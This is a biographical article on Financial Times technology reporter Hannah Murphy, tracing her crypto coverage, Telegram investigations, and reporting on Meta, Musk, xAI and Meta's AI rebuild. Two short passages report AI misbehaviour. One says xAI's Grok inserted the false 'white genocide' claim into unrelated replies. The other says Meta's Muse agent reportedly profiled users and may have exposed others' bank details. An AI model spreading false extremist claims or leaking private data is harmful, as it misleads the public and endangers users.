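# Hannah Murphy: career and reporting at the Financial Times

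## From financial reporting in London to technology in San Francisco

Hannah Murphy is a British journalist who covers technology companies for the Financial Times (FT), the London business daily. She joined the paper in 2015, reported on finance and later cryptocurrencies in London, and moved to San Francisco in January 2019. She has mainly covered social media there, especially Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. Both companies have since turned towards artificial intelligence, and some of Murphy's reporting is now about that.

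The FT dates from 1888, and the Japanese media group Nikkei bought it in 2015. It writes mostly for people in business, finance and government. In its 2026 recruitment notice, *San Francisco Correspondent*, the paper said it had a network of 700 reporters in 40 countries. A newsroom of that size divides its coverage into beats, each a subject or set of companies that a reporter is assigned to follow. Reporters often keep a beat for years, because much of its value lies in knowing people inside a company who will talk.

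Murphy is easily confused with Hannah Kuchler, who covered Facebook for the FT from San Francisco until early 2019, and with another Hannah Murphy, who works for ABC News in Australia.

### London, 2015 to 2018

Murphy joined the Financial Times in 2015, "originally as a finance reporter in London", according to the trade press article *FT's Facebook reporter switches to biotech, pharma beat* (Roush, 2019). *Hannah Murphy*, a biography on the website of the New York literary agency Aevitas Creative Management, fits that date. It describes a decade of writing about technology and finance, first from the UK and then from the US. Neither account includes the month she started, the desk she joined or any earlier employer.

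By February 2018, Murphy's work as a finance reporter included cryptocurrencies. The best dated evidence is the FT's announcement of "Bitcoin after the bubble", an evening discussion it held on 27 February, a couple of months after bitcoin's price had peaked. The announcement introduced her as "our FT reporter in London covering crypto". One of the speakers, David Gerard, a sceptic who had written a book on cryptocurrencies, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, reprinted it a few days beforehand in *News me at FT SEC vs ICOs Russia vs ICOs ICO buyers* (Gerard, 2018).

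The announcement listed Murphy alongside Gerard and Alex Batlin, the founder of Trustology and a former head of blockchain work at the bank BNY Mellon. Gerard (2018), in *News Financial Times UK Parliament SEC Overstock GDPR France Kleiman vs Wright*, described sitting up front with Batlin at the event while Murphy and an FT colleague, Kadhim Shubber, asked them about cryptocurrencies, investing, blockchain and initial coin offerings, in which a business raises money by selling new digital tokens. About a hundred people came.

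By then, crypto was a reasonable subject for a finance reporter to follow. In the same post, Gerard noted that the UK Parliament had just opened an inquiry into digital currencies. The public record doesn't list the stories Murphy wrote about crypto or show when it was added to the original finance beat, and the agency biography doesn't name any article from the London years. Crypto could have been a large part of the job for two years or a late addition during the boom of 2017.

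Murphy won an MHP 30 To Watch award in this period, though later biographies make it sound bigger than it was. The public relations firm MHP Communications runs the awards for young journalists in the British news media. Mayhew published the full list of winners for the scheme's seventh year in *Former Press Gazette news editor among top 30 young UK journalists named*. The judges chose 30 winners in eight categories from some 400 entries across more than 90 titles. Murphy was one of three winners in the financial category, along with Lucy White of City AM and William Turvill of the Mail on Sunday.

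Each category also had one top prize, called gold, and Turvill won it in the financial category. Professional Pensions' *PP journalist wins young journalist accolade* gives the same names, listing the eight gold winners separately from the other 22, who include Murphy. Murphy therefore won a place among the 30 but not the top prize in the financial category.

Aevitas Creative Management dates the award to 2018 and calls it "30 under 30 To Watch: Young Journalists of the Year", which could easily be mistaken for a single top prize. The "MHP Group" in the agency's version is easier to explain because the awards later used that name. HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle*, a speaker biography of another FT reporter, lists a gold at the "2023 MHP Group 30ToWatch Journalism awards".

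Murphy was one of 30 winners from about 400 entries, which is still a decent result. The judges came from ITN, CNN, the Daily Mail and elsewhere, and included the FT's motor industry correspondent, Peter Campbell. According to Professional Pensions, they looked for persistence, ingenuity, exclusives and the use of social media to find and spread stories. Neither list links winners to particular articles. Only the agency says Murphy won for covering financial services and cryptocurrencies, though the way the FT billed her that year makes this easy to believe.

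### The move to San Francisco

Murphy moved to San Francisco in January 2019 as the FT's new Facebook reporter, according to a report by Roush on 11 February. Kuchler was leaving the Facebook beat after five and a half years to cover American biotech, health care and pharmaceuticals. Kuchler, also named Hannah, had been in San Francisco since September 2013, so Facebook stories by an FT "Hannah" there before 2019 are Kuchler's. These include any on the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, when it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

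When Murphy moved from London to San Francisco, the subject of the reporting also changed, from finance and crypto to a single very large company. An undated speaker biography is good evidence that Murphy still used the earlier knowledge. HumanX's *Hannah Murphy*, written for an AI conference, describes a tech reporter who covers social media companies Meta, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube. It adds that Murphy "also helps cover crypto", especially where social media meets fintech (technology companies and products that provide financial services), as well as cybersecurity.

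Judging by the company names, the text was probably written between October 2021, when Facebook, Inc. became Meta, and July 2023, when Twitter became X, though the conference was still using it on a page for its April 2026 meeting. If so, Murphy was still doing some crypto reporting nearly three years or more after leaving London. Crypto also came up in Murphy's social media coverage. In 2024, Murphy reported on the finances of the messaging app Telegram, much of whose profit came from crypto dealings.

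Later descriptions of the job do not mention crypto. Around December 2024, Murphy greeted a wave of new followers on the social network Bluesky as a tech reporter covering Meta, X and "the billionaires that run them", meaning Mark Zuckerberg and Musk. In the same post, Murphy asked people who had worked for either man to get in touch by direct message or on the encrypted app Signal. Such requests are ordinary on a company beat, where current and former staff are often the best sources.

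The profile at the top of the account differed slightly. It described Murphy as a "tech correspondent" writing about X, Meta, TikTok and Telegram, "plus some AI, cyber and misinformation". Telegram was a new addition, and the profile no longer mentioned YouTube.

Murphy used the titles reporter and correspondent on the same account at around the same time, and HumanX still used "Tech Reporter" for the 2026 conference, so the change from reporter to correspondent is not evidence of a promotion. There is no public date for a change of title, or for when Murphy's job widened from covering Facebook to covering social media in general.

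Aevitas Creative Management goes further, saying that Murphy "leads the FT's social media coverage". The FT's own use of the word suggests that this makes her the main reporter on the subject rather than the manager of a team. Its 2026 recruitment notice seeks one correspondent to "lead" coverage of Meta, and lists the San Francisco bureau chief, Stephen Morris, and the technology news editor, Murad Ahmed, as contacts for questions about the role. The agency's biography also appears to be Murphy's own description of herself, since its line about "the billionaires who run them" is nearly word for word the one in the Bluesky post. That doesn't make it wrong, but the biography and the post shouldn't count as two independent sources.

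Other FT journalists were formally responsible for AI. Talking Biz News' *FT appoints Murgia as its artificial intelligence editor* reported that Madhumita Murgia would take a newly created post as the paper's lead correspondent on AI, working closely with the San Francisco tech reporters. HubSpot lists Criddle as the FT's AI correspondent, also in San Francisco. Murphy therefore came to AI through the companies she already covered, and she shares a byline with Criddle on some of the resulting stories.

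Joint bylines are common across Murphy's work, and the Financial Times told applicants in 2026 that sharing tips and bylines was "essential". In a typical case, on 1 April 2025, Murphy announced a scoop that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to invest in TikTok, as part of an effort led by Donald Trump to take the app out of Chinese ownership, and credited three colleagues, Antoine Gara, Ivan Levingston and George Hammond. The story covered both a social media company and the funding of a takeover, a familiar subject for Murphy, who started out in finance.

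In late 2024 Murphy also reported on Trump's threats against universities that study misinformation, quoting one frightened professor. In January 2025 she published a first-person piece about having eyelash extensions applied by an AI-powered robot, which she introduced to followers as "some real journalism" after a run of stories on tech billionaires and Trump. She concluded that fully automated beauty treatment was still some way off.

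### Conferences, broadcasting and the UK Tech Awards

Murphy's questioning of Gerard and Batlin in 2018 was an early example of what became a regular sideline. According to HumanX, she moderates panels for FT Live, the paper's events business, and at other conferences and gatherings of senior executives. HumanX's *Hannah Murphy*, a newer version of the speaker page, lists her in a 25-minute session called "AI, Identity, and the Future of Connection" at the HumanX meeting in San Francisco on 7 April 2026. The session covered how AI is changing the way people form relationships, on dating platforms and with businesses, and how far a company can go in responding to emotional signals before it oversteps.

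Murphy's broadcasting work is less well documented. HumanX mentions live slots and documentaries with the BBC and Channel 4, and the agency gives a similar account. Neither names a programme or a year, and they don't show how often Murphy appeared or which subjects Murphy discussed on air.

In 2025 Murphy won Tech Commentator of the Year at the UK Tech Awards, according to biographies published by Aevitas Creative Management and HumanX. The two texts are almost identical and surely share an origin, so they amount to a single source for the win, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. Murphy had posted about being on the shortlist on 30 September. The same biography lists a 2024 award from SABEW, an American association of business journalists, for reporting on Telegram. Murphy announced that award publicly in March 2025.

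### The vacancy of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the FT advertised for a San Francisco correspondent to cover nearly the same companies that Murphy covers, with applications due by 8 July. The job was to lead the paper's coverage of Meta while Zuckerberg "bets the company's future on artificial intelligence", and to cover X and TikTok's business in the United States. The FT wanted someone with a record of scoops and features who could get inside these companies and write about their founders.

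The notice doesn't mention Murphy or give a reason for the vacancy. She may have left the paper or moved to another beat there, or the subject may have grown too big for one reporter. The FT described its team of tech, finance and deals reporters as "growing" and invited internal and external candidates. The notice alone is not evidence that Murphy had left, and neither the agency nor HumanX mentions a new job.

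## Reporting on Telegram, Meta and X

Murphy's prize-winning work from San Francisco covered Telegram, a messaging app based in Dubai. In early 2024 Telegram had 900 million monthly users and only about 50 full-time employees. Pavel Durov, its Russian-born founder, owns the whole company and had not given a public interview since 2017.

### Telegram and Pavel Durov

Durov ended that silence in March 2024 by talking to the FT. The Irish Times' reprint of the resulting news story, *Telegram hits 900m users and nears profitability as founder considers IPO* (2024), names no author. But Murphy has since called the conversation "my interview", so she almost certainly conducted it.

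In the interview, Durov put revenue at "hundreds of millions of dollars", two years after Telegram began selling advertising and premium subscriptions, and hoped for a profit by 2025 at the latest. Each monthly user cost the company less than 70 cents a year. Telegram had also borrowed about $2bn by selling bonds, which holders could swap for shares at 10 to 20 per cent below the listing price if the company listed before the end of March 2026. The debt fell due that same year, so without a listing Telegram would have to repay it in cash or borrow again.

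Two unnamed people close to the matter expected a US listing, but Durov wouldn't give a date or place. He called the suggestion that the Kremlin might have some hold over Telegram "inaccurate". Researchers had warned that criminals and extremists were using the app, and Durov promised better moderation that year, partly with AI. He opposed policing what people said unless they crossed "red lines".

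Readers relied mostly on Durov's statements about Telegram's finances until the FT obtained the company's 2023 accounts. Fortune (2024) published the highlights that September. Revenue was $342mn, so the earlier description of "hundreds of millions" was accurate. But $130mn of it came from a crypto wallet built into the app, which the March story had not mentioned, so advertising and subscriptions brought in at most about $212mn. Fortune gave the year's net loss as $259mn, while the FT's later stories put it at $173mn. Fortune described its figure as the loss after development and operating expenses, so it may come from a different line of the accounts. Neither outlet explained the difference.

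French police detained Durov in Paris in August 2024. He faced preliminary charges over Telegram's alleged failure to deal with crime on the app and was released on bail. One of the charges carried a sentence of up to ten years.

The SABEW award was also for reporting on crime on Telegram. SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Awards* lists "Is Telegram's Pavel Durov running a new 'dark web'?" as the winner in the technology category for large newsrooms, and credits Murphy, Adrienne Klasa, Polina Ivanova and Christopher Miller. The dark web is a part of the internet that people reach through special software, and it is known for illegal markets.

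The award went to a team, though Aevitas Creative Management describes it as Murphy's, for "her investigative series" on Telegram. Murphy announced it as an award for the FT's coverage of Telegram and Durov, and linked to the interview. The entry may well have included several articles.

Today in the Markets' *Telegram*, a repost of an FT feature with nearly the same title, is probably part of that entry, though it has no byline. It opens with a channel of almost 26,000 subscribers that advertised a Glock pistol for $500, cocaine for $1,000 an ounce and cloned bank cards. Anyone with the app could have checked that the channel existed, but an advert doesn't prove that the seller had a gun to sell, and some of these sellers may have been swindling their customers. In BBC's *Telegram*, a reporter described coming across similar activity without looking for it, after strangers added the reporter's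 account to 82 groups within a few months, dozens of them busy and illegal.

Murphy returned to Telegram's finances in November 2024, with a colleague who posts on Bluesky as @bondhack. This time they had unaudited financial statements for the first half of the year and disclosures to investors dated 22 October. According to their article, *Telegram finances propped up by crypto gains as founder fights charges*, the company had revenue of $525mn in those six months, up 190 per cent on a year earlier, and a profit after tax of $335mn.

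One deal accounted for $225mn of Telegram's revenue and most of its growth. An unnamed party paid Telegram to make the cryptocurrency Toncoin the only way for small businesses to buy advertising on the app. The arrangement ended on 1 October, so Telegram couldn't count on that money again. Advertising brought in $120mn and subscriptions $119mn. Without the deal, revenue would have been about $300mn, still well above the roughly $181mn implied for the first half of 2023.

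The value of Telegram's crypto holdings rose from nearly $400mn to $1.3bn in six months, and the company also raised $353mn by selling digital assets. It then sold another $348mn of Toncoin after June. Telegram originally developed Toncoin, but outside developers took over the project after trouble with the American securities regulator in 2020. The coin's price still depends partly on confidence in Telegram and had fallen by about 10 per cent since Durov's arrest, which makes it a less reliable reserve than the same sum in dollars.

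Murphy's years covering finance and crypto in London were useful preparation for this kind of story. The reporters had to distinguish a one-off payment from regular income and understand why a company might be exposed to a coin it no longer officially ran. They also followed the price of Telegram's bonds, which had dropped to 87 cents on the dollar in August and recovered to 95. The price gave readers a measure of lenders' worry that didn't depend on statements from Durov or Telegram.

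Telegram declined to comment on the disclosures. In the documents, it told investors that the French case had no "material impact" on its operations because the allegations were against Durov, not the company. One unnamed person familiar with the matter called the crypto sales tactical and said advertising and subscriptions remained the long-term plan.

In a scoop on 22 May 2025, Murphy reported that Telegram had made a profit of $540mn in 2024, about $335mn of it in the first half. Telegram was offering investors $1.5bn of new bonds. It warned them that the French investigation could hinder a stock market listing, though the case might be resolved in 2025. Fortune (2025) repeated the profit figure the same day, crediting the FT, and noted that it was Telegram's first annual profit.

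The bond sale went better than planned. By December, according to Meduza's *Pavel Durov’s Russian biographer explains the tech-bro feudalism that drives Telegram* (2025), Telegram had raised $1.7bn, enough to pay off the debt due in 2026 with about $745mn left over, and expected a profit of more than $700mn for 2025. It had therefore dealt with the repayment deadline behind the March 2024 interview by borrowing again, without going public. French authorities had fully lifted Durov's travel ban in November.

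### Mark Zuckerberg's political turn

In January 2025 Murphy mentioned "my six years of covering him/Meta". Other outlets tend to credit the FT's Facebook stories to the paper rather than to individual reporters, so it is hard to identify which stories from the first years were hers. Her work is much easier to trace from late 2024, when she was posting regularly about Zuckerberg and Donald Trump.

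In one of those stories, Murphy and John Burn-Murdoch used data on social networks to ask whether Zuckerberg regretted limiting political posts on Threads, Meta's rival to X, since Bluesky was gaining far more than Threads from people leaving X. Another covered Meta's admission that it "overdid it" with some content moderation, when Zuckerberg wanted an "active role" in Trump's technology policy. Meta then gave $1mn to Trump's inauguration fund. Murphy noted that it had never donated to an inauguration before, and that Zuckerberg had wanted the company to be politically "neutral" earlier that year.

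Fortune reported the exit of Nick Clegg, Meta's policy chief, on 2 January, the appointment of Dana White, head of the martial arts promoter UFC, to the board on 6 January, and the end of professional fact-checking on 7 January. Murphy's list of changes over eight days also included the promotion of Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican, to be the public face of Meta, looser rules on hate speech, the end of diversity programmes and, last, Zuckerberg's call on Joe Rogan's podcast for more "masculine energy" in companies.

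Murphy's list brought together events that were already public. For instance, she relayed Axios's report about the diversity programmes. Her own, smaller scoop that month was that Zuckerberg was looking at buying a property in Washington as part of an effort to work more closely with the administration. In February, she, Michael Acton and another colleague reported that Meta and other American technology companies felt bolder about fighting European Union rules now that they had Trump's support.

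On 25 February, the FT published an analysis of why employees had done so little to protest. Murphy, who called it "our" analysis, said companies were suppressing dissent and staff were afraid of layoffs. One person quoted in it complained that a Silicon Valley employer was now like any other "union-busting top-down conglomerate". Fear is a plausible explanation, since the large technology companies had spent the previous few years cutting jobs. But some employees may have kept quiet because they agreed with their bosses or didn't care much, and they would have had less reason to call a reporter.

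Murphy's longest article on the subject was *How Mark Zuckerberg unleashed his inner brawler*, the FT Magazine cover story of 20 June 2025. Her reporting took months and included an attempt at a class in jiu-jitsu, Zuckerberg's sport. According to the Daily Beast's *Facebook Staff Have Trumpy New Secret Nickname for Zuckerberg*, she interviewed more than 40 people, most of them anonymous. The nickname in the headline was "Maga Mark", after Trump's slogan. Zuckerberg declined to be interviewed, but Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, spoke on the record.

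Several of those people thought Zuckerberg was being expedient. Meta had a lot to gain from a friendly administration, especially on regulation, and most of the changes came between Trump's election and his inauguration. There had been discussions about Zuckerberg advising the administration, possibly on the president's science and technology council. One former senior employee said everybody knew Zuckerberg had "kissed the ring", and wondered what he would do under the next president. Some on Trump's side were just as doubtful. A senior Senate aide wanted to see lasting changes before believing in them, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said Zuckerberg "can't be trusted".

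Bosworth and others argued that Zuckerberg had always been like this, that his colleagues knew it, and that the careful executive in a suit had been an act. One insider said that his real feelings had been "one inch underneath" the whole time. The Independent's *Zuckerberg’s political shift didn’t shock Meta staff* described the history behind this argument: Zuckerberg had drifted slowly to the right after years of criticism from politicians and the public, and he regretted having given in to government pressure over Covid misinformation.

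Bosworth works for Zuckerberg, and "authentic" is more flattering than "opportunist", so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. The anonymous insider had less to gain from saying the same thing. Both explanations could be right, since Zuckerberg could have held these views for years and waited to express them until doing so carried little risk. The former employee's question about the next president is a better test than his colleagues' memories, but nobody could answer it in 2025.

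Another former insider said that Zuckerberg "just wants people to like him" and had noticed how popular Musk was with other men in technology. This simpler explanation fits the gold chains and the new haircut better than a theory about regulation does, and it suggests that his politics could change again if his audience does.

Other outlets covered the same article very differently. The Daily Beast led with unhappy staff, some of whom described grief and betrayal, while The Independent reported in its headline that the shift hadn't shocked them. Meta declined to comment to either outlet. Murphy discussed the question again with Katie Harbath, a former Facebook executive, on *Trump's Tech Bros*, a Financial Times podcast hosted by Murad Ahmed. The programme also suggested a commercial motive, that Zuckerberg might be courting Trump to help Meta win the AI race.

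The 40 interviews are a lot for one profile, and many of them probably could not have been obtained without anonymity. Meta employees can lose their jobs for talking, and former employees may need the company's goodwill. Unnamed insiders are most useful on things they saw or heard. For example, one source familiar with a staff meeting said Zuckerberg in effect told employees who disliked the new direction that it was tough luck, which others who were there could confirm or deny.

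Insiders are much less reliable on Zuckerberg's motives, because even close colleagues are guessing. They are also a poor guide to opinion across a company with more than 70,000 employees. People who answer a public appeal for sources, like Murphy's on Bluesky, are likely to have a grievance or a point to make. The article is good evidence that some staff felt betrayed, but it doesn't show how many did.

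### Linda Yaccarino and Musk's political contacts

The same difficulty arises with Linda Yaccarino's resignation as chief executive of X on 9 July 2025. She had come from NBC in 2023 to win back advertisers. She left during an uproar over hate speech from Grok, the site's chatbot, and had not commented on it publicly, according to Fortune (2025).

Four days later, Murphy shared the FT's account of the "breakup" on Bluesky. According to the post, Musk felt that Yaccarino had not been open with him about X's standing with advertisers and had made it sound better than it was. He also wanted her to repair the company's finances faster. After his time running Doge, Trump's cost-cutting programme, he began making decisions on his own that surprised her. The post doesn't identify the article's authors or who described Musk's feelings.

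Most of this account is about what Musk and Yaccarino privately thought of each other, so its reliability depends heavily on which side the sources were on. The complaint about advertisers sounds like Musk's version and the one about surprise decisions like Yaccarino's. Including both makes the account more believable. The Guardian's *The CEO who never was* (10 July 2025) was more sympathetic to Yaccarino. It described Musk as the biggest obstacle to the job she had been hired to do, and mentioned his antisemitic post that had led Disney, Comcast and other large companies to pause their advertising.

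Musk had also publicly undercut Yaccarino long before Doge. In 2023 she told the FT that X was expanding its safety and election teams around the world. Musk confirmed the same day that the election integrity team was "gone", as Peers pointed out in *Linda Yaccarino May Have the Toughest CEO Job*. So the surprises of 2025 were probably an old habit getting worse.

Murphy also covered Musk's ties to British politicians. In late 2024 she and Anna Gross reported that Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, had recently renewed an acquaintance with Musk through Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist in London. They also reported that Tony Blair, also a former prime minister, had been speaking to Musk by phone, and that Musk was growing closer to Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK.

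But they were a poor guide to what Musk would do next. Within weeks, Murphy shared an FT report that Musk had been asking how Reform could remove Farage as leader and had been looking at possible replacements, including the Reform MP Rupert Lowe. The report relied on "people briefed on his thinking".

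## Reporting on artificial intelligence at Meta and xAI

Murphy's stories about artificial intelligence are mostly about what Zuckerberg and Musk were building and how much they were spending on it. The FT's specialists, including Madhumita Murgia, its AI editor since 2023, and Cristina Criddle, covered the subject as a whole.

### Early stories, February to June 2025

In a February 2025 story about American companies fighting European Union rules with Trump's backing, Murphy and her colleagues reported that Meta and others wanted weaker rules on AI as well as on market dominance.

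*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company 3 per cent of its global turnover and demand tests of a model before release. *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026) puts Meta's annual revenue at $201bn, which would make the fine about $6bn. Meta later declined to sign the code of practice that turns the Act's duties into practical steps, and Joel Kaplan said Europe was on the wrong path. The refusal fits the February story, though Meta might well have refused under another president.

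In April, Murphy and Criddle wrote about advertising agencies and start-ups that were trying to get brands into the answers of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People were starting to ask chatbots things they used to look up on Google. Murphy called it a new era of "SEO", or search engine optimisation, which means getting a website higher up in search results. The agencies had a service to sell, and clients would find its results harder to check than a search ranking because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

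This is also the closest to a story about OpenAI among those known to carry Murphy's byline. In her other work, OpenAI appears mostly as a rival that Meta hires from and loses people to.

In mid-May, Murphy and Criddle reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had been bringing up "white genocide" in replies to X users who had asked about unrelated topics. The phrase refers to a false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. People can often coax a chatbot into offensive answers, and its maker can then blame them. These users hadn't done so, so the fault almost certainly lay with xAI, in the model's training or its instructions. Because the replies were public, the story depended much less on unnamed insiders than most of Murphy's reporting on Musk.

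On 2 June, Murphy announced an FT scoop about xAI's finances. Her post didn't name the story's authors. The company was starting a $300mn share sale at a valuation of $113bn, the same price set in March when xAI bought X. Musk controlled both companies at the time of that deal, so outside investors had done little to test the price. The share sale tested it only slightly, because it covered less than 0.3 per cent of the group and a few enthusiastic buyers would have been enough to support the figure.

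Murphy reposted a comment that compared xAI's $113bn valuation with $61bn for Anthropic and $15bn for the AI search company Perplexity. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, since its valuation included the social network X. But X had been struggling to win back advertisers, so the comparison shows how much investors were paying for Musk's involvement.

A year later, xAI's position looked weaker. In May 2026, Murphy and Stephen Morris, the FT's San Francisco bureau chief, discussed the company on the FT's technology podcast, *FT Tech Tonic* (2026). According to the episode's description, xAI was lagging behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the question was whether a stock market listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would help. The description also linked to an FT article, without naming its authors, about Musk pushing out more of xAI's founders while its work on AI for coding faltered.

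### The hiring spree at Meta

Murphy's most detailed AI reporting has been on Meta. Its Llama 4 model had a disappointing reception in 2025, and Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI operation around newcomers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3bn for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, according to Fortune (2026). The deal brought in Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities.

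On 30 July, Murphy wrote that Zuckerberg wanted a unit that worked like a start-up, funded by a $1.8tn company but free of its bureaucracy. She added that investors, "and even insiders", had little idea of the unit's vision or budget, and asked whether he would succeed.

A month later, *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) made the unit look less free of bureaucracy than Zuckerberg had hoped. It opened with Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who within days of joining Meta threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork. Shortly afterwards, Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist.

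Four people familiar with the matter backed this up. Meta replied that Zhao had led the scientific work from the start and that it had waited until the team was in place to make the title official. That could be true even if Zhao had threatened to leave, so the reply does little to undermine the story. The FT article acknowledged that Wired had already reported the threat and some of the departures.

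Ethan Knight, a machine-learning scientist, left Meta within weeks of joining. Avi Verma, a former OpenAI researcher, completed Meta's onboarding but never turned up for his first day. Rishabh Agarwal, who had arrived in April, announced on X that he was leaving because he wanted "a different kind of risk". More than half a dozen longer-serving employees also said they were leaving, including two who worked on generative AI and had been at Meta for nine and ten years.

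Meta called the departures normal attrition. That is a reasonable explanation for the veterans, since the division had about 3,000 people and some were always going to leave in a summer of constant reorganisation. It is less convincing for the recruits, because Meta had offered some researchers nine-figure signing bonuses, and people don't usually leave such a well-paid new job within weeks.

Meta reorganised its AI work for the fourth time in six months, dividing the staff into four teams. It put its best-known recruits in a secretive team called TBD, for "to be determined". One research scientist joked on X that "one more reorg" would fix everything. TBD decided early on to stop actively working towards a public release of Llama Behemoth, Meta's largest model, after disappointing results.

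Several of Zuckerberg's old lieutenants lost standing. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw generative AI, because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Yann LeCun kept his post as a chief AI scientist but now reported to Wang, who was 28. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the work on Llama earlier that year, didn't get a team to run. Meta said Cox was still "heavily involved" in AI, including the systems that recommend posts to users.

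Readers can check most of those changes against an organisation chart, but the claims about working relationships are harder to judge. One person said Wang and Zuckerberg disagreed over how soon they could reach superintelligence, and that Zuckerberg wanted the team to go faster. Meta dismissed this as "manufactured tension" from "navel-gazing busybodies". With only one unnamed source and Meta's flat denial, readers have little evidence for deciding whether the claim is true.

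A former insider also said that some recruits hadn't received the computing power they had been promised. Meta answered that it believed TBD had more computing power per researcher than anyone else in the industry. Both could be right, because some researchers could still be waiting for machines even if the average was high.

The best evidence in the article was a memo to managers, seen by the FT, ordering a temporary pause in hiring across all of Meta Superintelligence Labs, except for business-critical jobs. This was a change of direction after a summer of enormous offers. Murphy and her colleagues also reported some support for the new leaders, especially Zhao and Nat Friedman, the former GitHub chief, who was to put the models into Meta's apps.

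### Alexandr Wang's first year

Murphy returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, on which she is the only named author. Golem, a German technology site, ran the article under that FT headline, and Ars Technica republished it on 3 June as *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*.

In April Meta had released Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's group, and Murphy called it the company's "most credible AI model yet". Wang had about 100 hand-picked researchers in a secure part of the Menlo Park headquarters. They needed special badges to enter, and other employees had occasionally tried to sneak in. Zuckerberg also had an office there, which fits the earlier accounts of him as deeply involved or, to his critics, micromanaging.

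Some of the previous summer's troubles had continued. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months. Several people told Murphy that an attempt to write new code for training models had run into difficulty. Muse Spark, which was meant to replace the failed Llama 4, used some of Meta's existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with that model. This was sensible engineering but fit awkwardly with the idea of a clean start.

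The people Murphy interviewed disagreed about how much of an achievement Muse Spark was. Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and formerly Meta's vice president of AI research, called the amount of work done in such a short time "very impressive". He said Wang knew what he didn't know and was willing to listen. A former Meta AI employee said the leaders had "set a pretty low bar" for the model, while other labs were "moving fast". As in the Zuckerberg profile, Murphy's sources gave their praise on the record and most of their criticism anonymously.

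Salakhutdinov and the former employee were answering slightly different questions, since a team can do a great deal in a year from a bad starting position and still be behind. Meta's own account of Muse Spark in April fits that description. Fortune reported that the model scored 42.8 per cent on HealthBench Hard, a difficult test of health questions, which was slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and far better than the Anthropic and Google models in the comparison. But Meta admitted to gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself, the abilities that businesses were paying Anthropic and OpenAI for.

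Other outlets were about as cautious as Murphy that June, or more so. Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?* quoted CNBC's assessment that Meta was "at least back on the map" but still far behind its three main rivals in the market. Semafor doubted that Meta's models would ever catch up with the leaders and questioned why Meta wanted the biggest models, since an assistant for billions of people has to be cheap to run. Andrew Bosworth had just apologised to staff for large layoffs and mistakes over AI.

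Murphy and Criddle, the Financial Times' AI correspondent, discussed the same spending that month on the paper's *FT Tech Tonic* podcast, in an episode called "Zuckerberg's $100bn gamble". Murad Ahmed asked them whether consumers would want Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence". Murphy also appeared on the podcast to discuss Musk's AI company.

### Muse Wonder and the Muse agent

Murphy has no known byline on an AI article after June 2026, so the evidence about what Wang did next comes from other outlets. Wang's supporters had told Murphy that new models would arrive within months and could narrow the gap. They were right about the timing. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and Fortune (2026) described its efforts to catch up as speeding up. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 followed in August and September. The developer Simon Willison, who runs an unusual test, independent of Meta, in which each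 new model draws a pelican on a bicycle, found the improvements between them "material".

On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a version of it called Muse Wonder Full. Both were bigger and slower than Muse Spark, and Meta had trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Nusca reported that Meta's benchmarks showed the two models performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but Constantin wrote that Meta had published no benchmarks. Nusca's account is probably more accurate, because it describes and links to a post with the results.

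That is a much stronger position than Murphy's more sceptical sources expected. The former employee's warning about other labs was also correct. In April Meta was comparing itself with GPT-5.4, and six months later the standard was GPT-6 Astra. Meta seems to have improved even faster than it needed to just to keep its position. Semafor's doubt that Meta would ever catch up now looks too strong, at least for model quality.

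It is much less clear whether the money was well spent. Murphy had reported that investors wanted evidence of revenue, and they were still waiting for it in October. Meta was spending $145bn on capital investment, while advertising accounted for more than 98 per cent of its sales. A Deutsche Bank analyst thought Muse, a personal AI agent Meta had launched in September, could bring in up to 8 per cent of revenue by 2030, or about $36bn. Better AI may also improve Meta's advert targeting, as Murphy noted, and the income from that would not be counted as subscriptions.

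Meta's handling of Muse Wonder also confirmed that the company had become less willing to share its technology. Meta used to publish the weights of its main models, the numbers that let others run and modify a model themselves. It kept Muse Wonder's weights private and on 15 October released a less capable model, Muse Spark Open. Wang gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons for generally holding back the most powerful models.

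Constantin pointed out that Zuckerberg had said close to the opposite five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements are less contradictory than that suggests, because Zuckerberg was complaining about models that the public couldn't use at all, while Meta was offering Muse Wonder as a product and withholding only the weights. Still, Meta would also like to stop competitors from copying its best work, which makes safety a convenient reason to withhold them.

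Meta's Muse agent has its own computer and works on a user's behalf around the clock, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. It needs access to a lot of private information to be useful. On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, said he was leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse built profiles of its users and might have shown people other users' details, including bank balances.

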